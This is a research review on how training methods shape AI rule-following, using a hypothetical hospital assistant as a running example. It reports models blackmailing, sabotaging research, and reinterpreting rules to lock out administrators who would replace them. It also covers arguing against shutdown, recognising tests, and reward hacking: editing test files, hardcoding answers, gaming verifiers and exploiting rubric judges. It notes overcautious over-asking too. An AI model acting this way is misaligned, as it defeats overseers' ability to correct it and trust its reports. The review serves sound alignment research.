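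### Bare rules, explanations and sub-rules

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how far to rely on rules, and both mostly use general arguments. Li and colleagues compared the options experimentally by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required. The second added the values and reasons behind each rule. The third instead divided each rule into many sub-rules and was as long as the second. The researchers generated equal amounts of training data from each spec, so that neither addition would have an advantage just from more text.

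Both additions lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the agentic test. The difference between them was clearest in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The hospital's assistant might reason that it has a duty to protect patients' records, that its replacement would be less careful with them, and that it should therefore lock the administrators out. These are the rates of policy misuse:

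| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is a good argument for explaining rules. If a rule about protecting records comes without a reason, the model has to work out the purpose itself, and a model under threat of replacement may choose one that suits it. If the spec says the rule exists so that patients can trust the hospital's staff with their records, locking out the staff is much harder to justify. Extra sub-rules help only if one of them covers the excuse the model uses.

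The evidence is still thin for such a broad disagreement, because it comes from five rules on one subject and two models of 32 billion parameters. Sub-rules also improved behaviour overall. Neither company has adopted an extreme position. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as "covering both background values and explicit, legible rules", and Anthropic's constitution includes some absolute prohibitions. These results suggest that the rules most in need of an explanation are those a model could use as an excuse.

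### Copies of the test against general advice

Kutasov and colleagues asked a similar question about Anthropic's own models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to do wrong, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The researchers generated about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant resists the temptation, checked with a judge that it behaved well in every one, and fine-tuned the model on them. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

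They then changed the responses by adding instructions to the prompt used to generate the data, such as to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in both datasets, but in the new one it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. The table shows the effect of this and later changes.

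| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reasons, but the reasoned responses may have worked better partly because they differed more from what the model already did. The responses in the first set were ones the model gave by default, and it already behaved well 78% of the time, so training on them could not teach it much.

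The most striking result is in the last row, where about 3 million tokens of advice data had as much effect as 85 million tokens of near-copies. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the grid an automated defence should be able to shut down without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the decision should involve others at the company, and suggests quicker ways for people to approve urgent measures.

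Without the rewriting step, the format alone barely helped. The misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out a step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. The content of the answers therefore mattered far more than how realistic the questions were. Rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the ablation can't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better advice.

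The advice was also somewhat related to the test. To generate it, the researchers described the problem they were worried about, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked Claude which principles in the constitution were relevant. As in the Qwen experiment, the test took a new form but covered much the same moral subject as the advice.

An automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour gives better evidence of generalisation. The model trained on advice scored best overall. Training on near-copies without the added reasoning improved the honeypot results but not the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider this dangerous because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. They point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far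 more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the example only illustrates the danger.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail in another model from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't discuss such scenarios and the stories were not about blackmail. Larger collections worked better, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off at 350 million tokens.

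Some of the improvement came from changing the setting of the training conversations rather than from reasons. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task, the model improved faster on the honeypots. Small changes of setting could also make behaviour worse. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so a hospital that renamed its assistant would want to repeat its tests.

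### Documents that made little difference

In March 2026, two months before these results, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a discouraging one. Researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models, on 230,000 documents in which a fictional AI faces a choice and acts well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third on none of these documents. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks.

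On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents. In conversations, the copy trained on good behaviour usually scored about the same as the copy trained on bad behaviour. When the three models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

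The documents were invented scenarios that described what some AI did and why it rejected the alternative. They did not discuss a spec or explain what this model's developer wanted from it. The model also received no later demonstrations of good behaviour to connect with the documents. Li and colleagues had found that documents without demonstrations achieved far less than the two together, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

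These findings are not fully consistent, though. Anthropic's stories were fiction too, and they helped even when only general chat training followed. Later training is a likely reason for the difference. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Nobody has yet tested both sets of documents with the same later training.

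One of OpenAI's findings fits poorly with the idea that reasons guide generalisation. In the conversation tests, the models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs, the model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly did best. OpenAI suggests the documents may simply have made AI safety more prominent for the model. If so, the documents' subject could matter more than their recommendations.

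A later experiment trained a 120-billion-parameter open model on documents about Anthropic's constitution mixed with ordinary pretraining text. Compared with a model trained only on the ordinary text, the rate of blackmail was 18.5 percentage points lower immediately afterwards, 18.7 points lower after fine-tuning for chat and 17.5 points lower after further training on mathematics. This is an encouraging result for documents based on an actual constitution, but early improvements in resisting pressure from users and handling conflicts between values disappeared after fine-tuning. Including passages of explicit reasoning in the documents made no lasting difference, which is mild evidence against the view that giving reasons is what makes this training work, though the passages may just have been too vague.

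Google DeepMind adapted the methods of Li and Kutasov to Gemini 3 Flash. Its researchers wrote a short list of desirable traits and used it to generate documents and conversations. They then tested the model on tasks that differed from the training data in some way, such as playing a therapist whose client has increasingly severe delusions. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests, and training on the documents improved results on most of them. Getting the documents to work took many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

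Google DeepMind also describes an unusual failure on new inputs, in which the model applies a principle too widely. The researchers trained the model on generated examples of it asking for clarification when a request was unclear. It then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" Every example was reasonable, but none showed a clear request that needed only an answer. A network trained on many cases of "if X, then Y" can reduce its loss by learning "always Y". The hospital could make the same mistake if it trained only on messages that call for discretion, and its assistant might then refuse to give a patient's name to the surgeon. The researchers' most successful document explained when a trait doesn't apply and how to weigh it against others. They suspect that this helps, but they did not test it separately.

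### Broad improvement without documents

Reinforcement learning can also produce broad generalisation without explanatory documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of new data to an otherwise standard course of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, in the form of realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. One conversation might test whether the model admits uncertainty about a scientific conclusion when the user wants a firm answer. The model had no earlier training on documents about these traits.

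Compared with a model trained with the same amount of computing power, it did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks outside the training data, including tests of deception, reward hacking and compliance with OpenAI's spec. The count includes small improvements, and many of the benchmarks measure related things, so the result is weaker evidence than 44 independent successes would be.

The more informative tests held back whole subjects. When the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the new data, the model still improved on health questions graded against criteria written by doctors. When they trained it only on health conversations, it improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. Generalising to a new subject is harder than generalising to a new format, and the agentic misalignment experiments with documents include no comparable test.

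Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether prompts and fine-tuning could make the model behave worse. Prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona lowered its scores less than those of the comparison model, while prompts that encouraged helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. The model was also harder to corrupt by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, especially outside medicine. But the comparison model in that test had not been trained with any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the resistance.

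These results weaken the claim that a model needs to be told why. They are consistent with the Bayesian argument, since varied examples can rule out many unintended rules without explanation. The hospital could likewise use a few well-chosen examples to show the model that the intended rule is "protect privacy" and not "distrust landlords". This may be simpler than writing documents when there are only a few likely confusions, but developers have to think of them first.

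### Is it the reason that helps?

Experiments on large models change many things at once, so de la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea on a small model with a trivial rule. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems in which the final answer always appeared in a box, then asked it other kinds of questions, such as what gift to buy. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these questions after training on the examples alone, and 94.5% after training on the same examples with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" added before each response.

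The sentence states the rule without giving a reason for it, but it specifies that the rule applies everywhere, which the mathematics examples leave open. The mechanism seems to be that the trained model writes the sentence and then follows it. The model boxed just as many answers (97.4%) when the researchers excluded the boxed part of each example from the loss, so that training never directly rewarded boxing.

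In a control experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes: "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to non-mathematical questions. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, but all the rates were higher than with the examples alone. The researchers have no explanation. Perhaps any fixed opening makes a new question look more like the training data, so the model continues as it did in training. Much of the apparent benefit of stating a reason can therefore come from irrelevant text. None of the experiments on larger models included a control with irrelevant sentences.

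The same researchers found that detailed reasoning also strengthens undesirable behaviour. They trained a small model to argue against being shut down. In new situations, it did so most strongly when the training responses had spelled out why its continued operation mattered. A developer whose documents contain a bad argument should expect the model to generalise from that argument too.

### Whether the effect lasts

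Later training can erase a rule that a model has learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on documents about animal welfare and found that the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless later fine-tuning could erase the good behaviour of Li and colleagues' models without reducing their abilities. The behaviour survived better in models trained on documents first than in models trained only on demonstrations.

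This gives documents an advantage that doesn't show up in tests run right after training. But durability varies too much between experiments for a developer to assume it. If the hospital fine-tunes a commercial model on its own billing records, it may weaken principles that the developer tested, and the hospital would notice only by running the tests again.

### How far to trust the tests

The favourable results rely heavily on a few honeypots, and a model might behave well in a honeypot because it recognises the situation as a test. Training on documents about AI safety could make models more likely to recognise these tests, since many of the documents describe similar situations. OpenAI says its experiment did not control for this possibility, and it might explain why even documents about misbehaving AIs improved some scores. Kutasov and colleagues partly addressed the problem by using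 models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the agentic misalignment test. Those models could not have read about the test, but they could still have noticed that the story was contrived.

Most of the evidence also comes from companies testing their own methods on their own models. There is no sign of bad faith, and OpenAI published a failure. Selection is a more serious problem. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of their datasets was one of the most important parts of the work. If researchers keep the version with the best honeypot score, they are fitting the data to the honeypots, even if the data contains none. The wider audit reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because the company also designed the audit. Google DeepMind's results on a different model are therefore valuable, particularly since its researchers reported how often the method failed.

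Finally, the best-known tests have become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of two of the published agentic misalignment scenarios, blackmail and corporate espionage, on four newer models from three companies. None of the models took the harmful action, with or without the prompting technique being tested. The researchers concluded that the scenarios had been public long enough for developers to have trained their models to refuse them. A score near zero on these scenarios is now weak evidence of which training method works better, or of how a model would behave in a situation its developer had not thought of.

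## How a network can satisfy a formula without obeying the rule

A logical loss can be gamed, even though an exact formula looks much harder to game than a judge, because the loss is computed from the network's own estimates, and training can change those. Programs that check a finished answer are different. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that score answers during training, another survey presents such programs as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

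### Where the gradient goes

Take the earlier message, for which the network gives a probability of p = 0.8 that it contains a patient's name and has a probability of q = 0.6 of sending it outside. The semantic loss of Name → ¬External is −ln(1 − pq), so its slopes are

∂L/∂q = p/(1 − pq) = 0.8/0.52 ≈ 1.54 for External, and

∂L/∂p = q/(1 − pq) = 0.6/0.52 ≈ 1.15 for Name.

Training therefore pushes the network to stop recognising the name three quarters as hard as it pushes it to keep the message inside.

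Suppose training could adjust the two probabilities directly, using only this message and this loss. It would keep p² − q² constant, here at 0.28, and would finish with q = 0 and p = √0.28, or about 0.53. The network would keep the message inside but could barely tell whether it contained a name. If p had started at 0.5, training would finish with p = 0 and q = 0.33. The network would then send the message outside a third of the time, but the loss would be zero because the network would detect no name, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

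Labels can prevent this. If a clerk has marked the message as containing a name, the ordinary loss −ln p pushes p up with a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25, slightly more than the rule's downward push of 1.15. But if the hospital gives the rule a weight of 9, the downward push is 10.4, which outweighs the label's upward push until q has fallen a long way. Unlabelled messages, where a formula should be most useful, have no label loss to counter the downward push.

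### The raven paradox

"All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". If an example of a statement supports both that statement and any equivalent one, then a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black. The philosopher Carl Hempel discussed this puzzle, the raven paradox, in 1945.

The hospital's rule has the same form. It is equivalent to "messages that go outside contain no name", so every lunch invitation that leaves the building is an example of it. Suppose a batch has 5 messages like the one above and 95 ordinary ones with p = 0.1 and q = 0.7. About 81% of the total slope then acts on Name. Most of this pressure is correct because the ordinary messages contain no names. But the same parameters produce the estimate for every message, so the pressure also affects the estimates for the five messages that do contain names. *Reduced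 Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) calls this "implication bias".

The imbalance can be very large. In *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Differentiable Reasoning*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2019) trained a network to identify objects in photographs and detect which were parts of others, using 7 labelled pictures, 2,128 unlabelled ones and rules about which objects have which parts. On average, training pushed about 100 times harder to make the "if" part of a rule false than to make the "then" part true. Adding the rules raised precision on object types only from 0.440 to 0.455.

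To fix this, they divided each kind of push by its total and then chose how much of the training should go to the "then" part. With a share of 25%, precision rose to 0.517, an improvement about five times as large as the unweighted rules gave. They compared the shares on the same 200 pictures they used for the final scores, which could inflate the best result, but shares of 10%, 50% and 75% also did much better than the unweighted rules. With a share of 100%, precision fell to 0.435, below that of the network trained without rules, because this removed the pushes against the "if" part. Those pushes were nearly always correct, since most objects are not the kind a given rule is about.

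The choice of fuzzy implication also changes the balance. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) trained networks to read handwritten digits using labels for 1% of the images. They used rules of the form "if two images both show a 0, they show the same digit".

| Version of "if … then" | Share of slope on the "then" part | "Then" pushes that were correct | Digits read correctly |
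|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | – | – | 95.0% |
| Reichenbach | 8% | 85% | 96.9% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 10% | 88% | 96.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 50% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Goguen | 86% | 1% | 94.0% |
| Gödel | 100% | 7% | 90.6% |

The Gödel version did worst, even though it never pushes on the "if" part and so might seem to solve the hospital's problem. It raises the "then" part even when the network gives both parts a low probability, and 93% of its pushes were wrong. The best result, 97.3%, came from a modified Reichenbach version with a smaller slope where the rule is already nearly true or nearly false. None of these formulas can determine whether a particular message really contains a name, and training would need that information to push in the right direction.

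### A direct test

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a task that makes vacuous satisfaction easy to see. They removed the labels from every handwritten 6 and gave the network a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) ran a version of this test on several systems. The results are averages over ten runs, in per cent.

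| Method | Upside-down 6s not read as 9 | Upright 6s read as 6 | All digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 88.4 |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.1 |
| Logic tensor network | 99.6 | 7.8 | 60.5 |
| Dual variables | 96.9 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| Matrix encoding | 77.7 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 |

When trained without the rule, the network read two thirds of the upside-down 6s as 9s, which is the ability it needed to learn the rule. Training with semantic loss removed this ability. The network then satisfied the rule on every image but still recognised no 6s, and its overall accuracy was 12 points lower than without the rule.

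Li and colleagues' own remedy, the "dual variables" in the table, gives the two ways of satisfying the rule ("not a 9 upside down" and "a 6") separate weights, which training adjusts for each image. They reported 98.8% accuracy with it, so its failure in Takemura and Inoue's later test is surprising. That test used only five training passes through 10,000 examples, and the method may need longer training or more careful tuning.

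Takemura and Inoue's matrix encoding ties each network output to one statement in the formula. They argue that the network can then satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. Their figures don't quite support this, because the network learned to recognise 6s but still read fewer than half of the upside-down 6s as 9s. DeepStochLog, a method based on probabilistic grammars, did best on this test, but on another digit dataset it recognised only 57% of the 6s.

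A more dependable solution is to take the "if" part from labels or from a separate detector that training can't change, as with the guarded quantifier in logic tensor networks.

### From fixed data to a model's own actions

So far, the hospital has chosen the messages and the network has only made predictions about them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the messages that the program scores. Pseudo-semantic loss is in between, because it scores small variations on texts that the model has sampled. A program that checks the finished message, like a judge, gives the model no reason to stop recognising names, but the model can now learn to write messages that pass the check. It can make Name false by writing "Mr O." or "O-s-e-i", or by writing nothing.

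The network can also break the rule when doing so raises its reward by more than the penalty. Suppose a message to the billing contractor resolves a query 50% of the time without the patient's name and 95% of the time with it. The network receives a reward of 1 for resolving the query and a penalty of c for breaking the rule by naming the patient. Its average reward is 0.95 − c if it names the patient and 0.5 if it doesn't. If c is 0.4, the best policy is to name the patient every time. If c is 0.5, the best policy is never to name the patient, but the network would still break the rule in any task where doing so raised its average reward by more than 0.5 before the penalty.

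This differs from training on the staff's records, where a heavier penalty reduced violations gradually. Semantic loss is harder to outweigh than a fixed penalty because it grows without limit as the probability of a violation approaches 1. If it has weight w and breaking the rule gains g, the optimal probability of a violation is 1 − w/g, or zero if w is at least g. With g = 0.45 and w = 0.1, the model would still break the rule 78% of the time. Li and colleagues argue more generally that a penalty's effectiveness depends strongly on its weight and may suffer when the objectives compete.

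### When the formula is only a proxy

A model can also obey a formula completely and still do what the formula was supposed to prevent. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, used a list of banned words to reduce toxicity. When the original GPT-2 could not write any of the listed words, it still produced toxic text for 57.9% of the toxic prompts, down from 67.3% without the ban.

GPT-2 was trained without the ban, so it had not learned to exploit the gap that already existed between the list and toxicity. Reinforcement learning could make a model exploit such a gap, for example if users rewarded scathing replies and the only penalty was for listed words.

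### Gaming an exact checker

The cleanest evidence comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), in which the checker was a logic program that made no mistakes about the formula it was given. The study gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a short general rule that explained the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested whether the answer classified all the listed trains correctly.

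Some models just listed the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. This passes the check but doesn't explain why any train goes east. Similarly, if the hospital asked for a rule about which messages to keep inside and tested it on last month's mail, a list of message numbers would pass. Other answers looked like rules but named a particular car from each eastbound train. Helff and colleagues suspect that training may reward models for concealing the exploit, but the models may have written it as a rule only because the prompt asked for one.

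To detect these shortcuts, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, left other properties such as colour unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A general rule still works, but a list of names fails. They tested each model on 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. These are some of the results on the 250 hardest.

| Model | Solved with a rule that survived renaming | Shortcuts (number of tasks) |
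|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained by reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards take shortcuts. None of the other models they tested took one, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained this way, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more useful. OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and took 13 shortcuts across all 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3 took none.

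A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the checker can cause the behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. With the original checker, the score the model was trained on and its score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The first then kept rising while the second levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward was 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

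That result is convincing for one kind of task and one run per checker. But the gap measures only shortcuts that renaming exposes. A model could list the colour and other properties of every car in every eastbound train, and the list would pass both checks. New trains would better test whether the rule was general.

Coding agents game unit tests in much the same way. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly.

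In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. They passed nearly all the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones, especially in large projects. Instead of writing a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the visible test inputs.

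Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between performance on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking. This probably overcounts, because an agent that didn't game the tests but failed to make its features work together would produce the same gap, and weaker models did have larger gaps. The impossible coding problems OpenAI used, some with an unachievable time limit, avoid this ambiguity.

### What an exact checker is good for

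Defenders of logic can fairly reply that flattery and persuasion don't work on a program. Its mistakes are also repeatable, so engineers can reproduce one, find the cause and edit the formula. Helff and colleagues did this when they added the renaming step, and the model did not start listing trains in the new training run.

The reply holds for the hospital's invoice numbers because a program reads the finished message, the hospital only wants to check the format, and the model can't access the program. It doesn't hold for a logical loss whose predicates come from the network being trained, because the network can change the evidence that the formula uses. It also fails if the model can edit the checker, as the agents in *EvilGenie* could edit their tests.

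When a checker repeats the same mistake, an exploit that works once will work every time until someone notices it. Mistakes that only withhold rewards from correct answers are less dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. A model trained with such a checker may learn to prefer certain notation, but it can't use these errors to get credit for a wrong answer.

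Someone also has to find the loophole before closing it, and a program that checks only its formula won't detect that the formula is incomplete. Gabor and colleagues found that a language-model judge was very good at spotting clear cheating, and that hidden tests added little.

For the rule about names, the hospital could keep editing the formula as it found loopholes, adding initials, then nicknames, then room numbers. Each edit would close a loophole, but the formula would still allow "the retired judge with the rare blood disease". To catch that, the hospital would need a predicate for "identifies a patient", which no short program can compute.

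## How a model can satisfy a judge without following the principle

A judge can detect when a message identifies a patient without naming them, but a model trained on the judge's scores may still learn to score well without protecting privacy.

The judge may give credit the written standard doesn't allow, such as marks for a solemn opening about confidentiality. Or it may correctly apply a standard that omits something important. If the hospital's rubric has criteria for explaining a billing error and leaving out the patient's name, but none for getting the amount right, a message with an invented amount earns full marks. A better judge would help with the first problem but not the second.

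### Credit that the standard doesn't allow

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated the two failures by having different judges grade the same answers. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and another on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge in each run was either GPT-4o-mini, which is fairly weak, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a reference panel on 92% of criteria. The panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, took no part in training.

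Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only newly gained credit. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge accepted but had not accepted at the previous check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the hospital's model gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. If one panel member accepts that criterion, the rate is zero.

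| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger models were no less prone to this. With the weak judge in medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The increase in this rate is better evidence of hacking than its level. Even a model that had stopped learning would have a rate above zero, because its answers vary from one check to the next and the judge wrongly accepts some of them. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, so mistakes make up more of the new credits. But other measures show that the answers got worse. For the medical model trained with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while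 the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the same model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28, losing about a fifth of its improvement. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.32 and stayed there.

The panel is not clearly more accurate than the strong judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement with medical and science experts, the strong judge and all three panel members scored about 80 out of 100, and the weak judge scored about 75. Some of the remaining "exploitation" under the strong judge could therefore be the panel's mistakes.

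Language models sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of error:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts.
- In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or had left unsupported.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic but the wrong claim.

The most common specific mistake, at 32.9%, was giving full credit when only half of an "A and B" criterion was met, even though the instructions told the judge to require every part. The hospital's judge might pass a reply on "explains the error and gives the invoice number" when the reply only explains the error. A formula rules out this mistake, because A ∧ B is false whenever B is false. The hospital could get the same protection by asking the judge about A and B separately and having a program combine the answers. This would not prevent the other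 two kinds of error, which concern whether A itself is true.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model has exploited, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They tested four features (particular words, a fixed format, a phrase of blessing, and praise for the answer itself), each on an instruction-following task and on health conversations. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478.

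The model usually began exploiting a feature sooner when that feature was common in good answers. Early in training on health conversations, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the model began to exploit them at step 68. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both tasks. If this pattern holds beyond six runs, the hospital should worry most about a judge that overvalues something good messages often contain, such as a line about confidentiality.

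Self-praise was slow to appear but did the most damage. The model that learned it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. The bonus was large and consistent, so these results don't show how often real judges have a bias this strong.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs, without access to the separate scores. In five of the six runs, it identified when the hacking began to within 16 steps. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

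### Standards that leave something out

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the second failure using the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel of three judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without the rubrics.

| Rating without the rubric | Untrained | Trained |
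|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that criteria rewarding answers for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length. The share of criteria satisfied rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, from 26% to 60%, while the safety rating fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour "rubric exploitation", in which a model scores well on the criteria while violating their spirit.

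However, the judges without rubrics were not entirely neutral. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the untrained model. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 lower than the untrained model's.

A rubric can also contain a wrong criterion, especially if a language model wrote it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question demands a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on prevention for "0.0%". An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that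 the evidence gives no probability scored 36.

For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score highly. This attack succeeded if the answer scored at least as well as an honest one but made claims that a prepared list ruled out. Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, and on 36% to 98% of 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. No attack succeeded against rubrics based on the prepared list, but this was almost guaranteed because the same list defined success.

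Telling the rubric writers to reward faithfulness to the evidence helped only partly. On the difficult tasks, the success rates for three models fell from 36%, 42% and 67% to 22%, 36% and 49%. The exact figures depend heavily on which model checks the answers for forbidden claims. When the researchers changed only that model, the rate on one set of 45 answers went from 33% to 76%. The attacker could read the rubric, which a model in ordinary training can't do, so these rates measure how exploitable the rubrics are rather than how often a model would exploit them in ordinary training.

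### Adding up the marks

Even with sensible criteria and a careful judge, a rubric can reward bad answers because of how it combines the marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on identically worded medical criteria with different ways of combining the marks. Another judge then scored the answers for appropriateness, using doctors' criteria that were not used in training. One of these criteria was that an answer should state an emergency referral clearly and not bury it in text.

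| How the marks became a reward | Appropriateness | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate marks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria grouped with a logical "and" | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the usual weighted sum raised the HealthBench score but more than halved the appropriateness score. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. A version that gave answers 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

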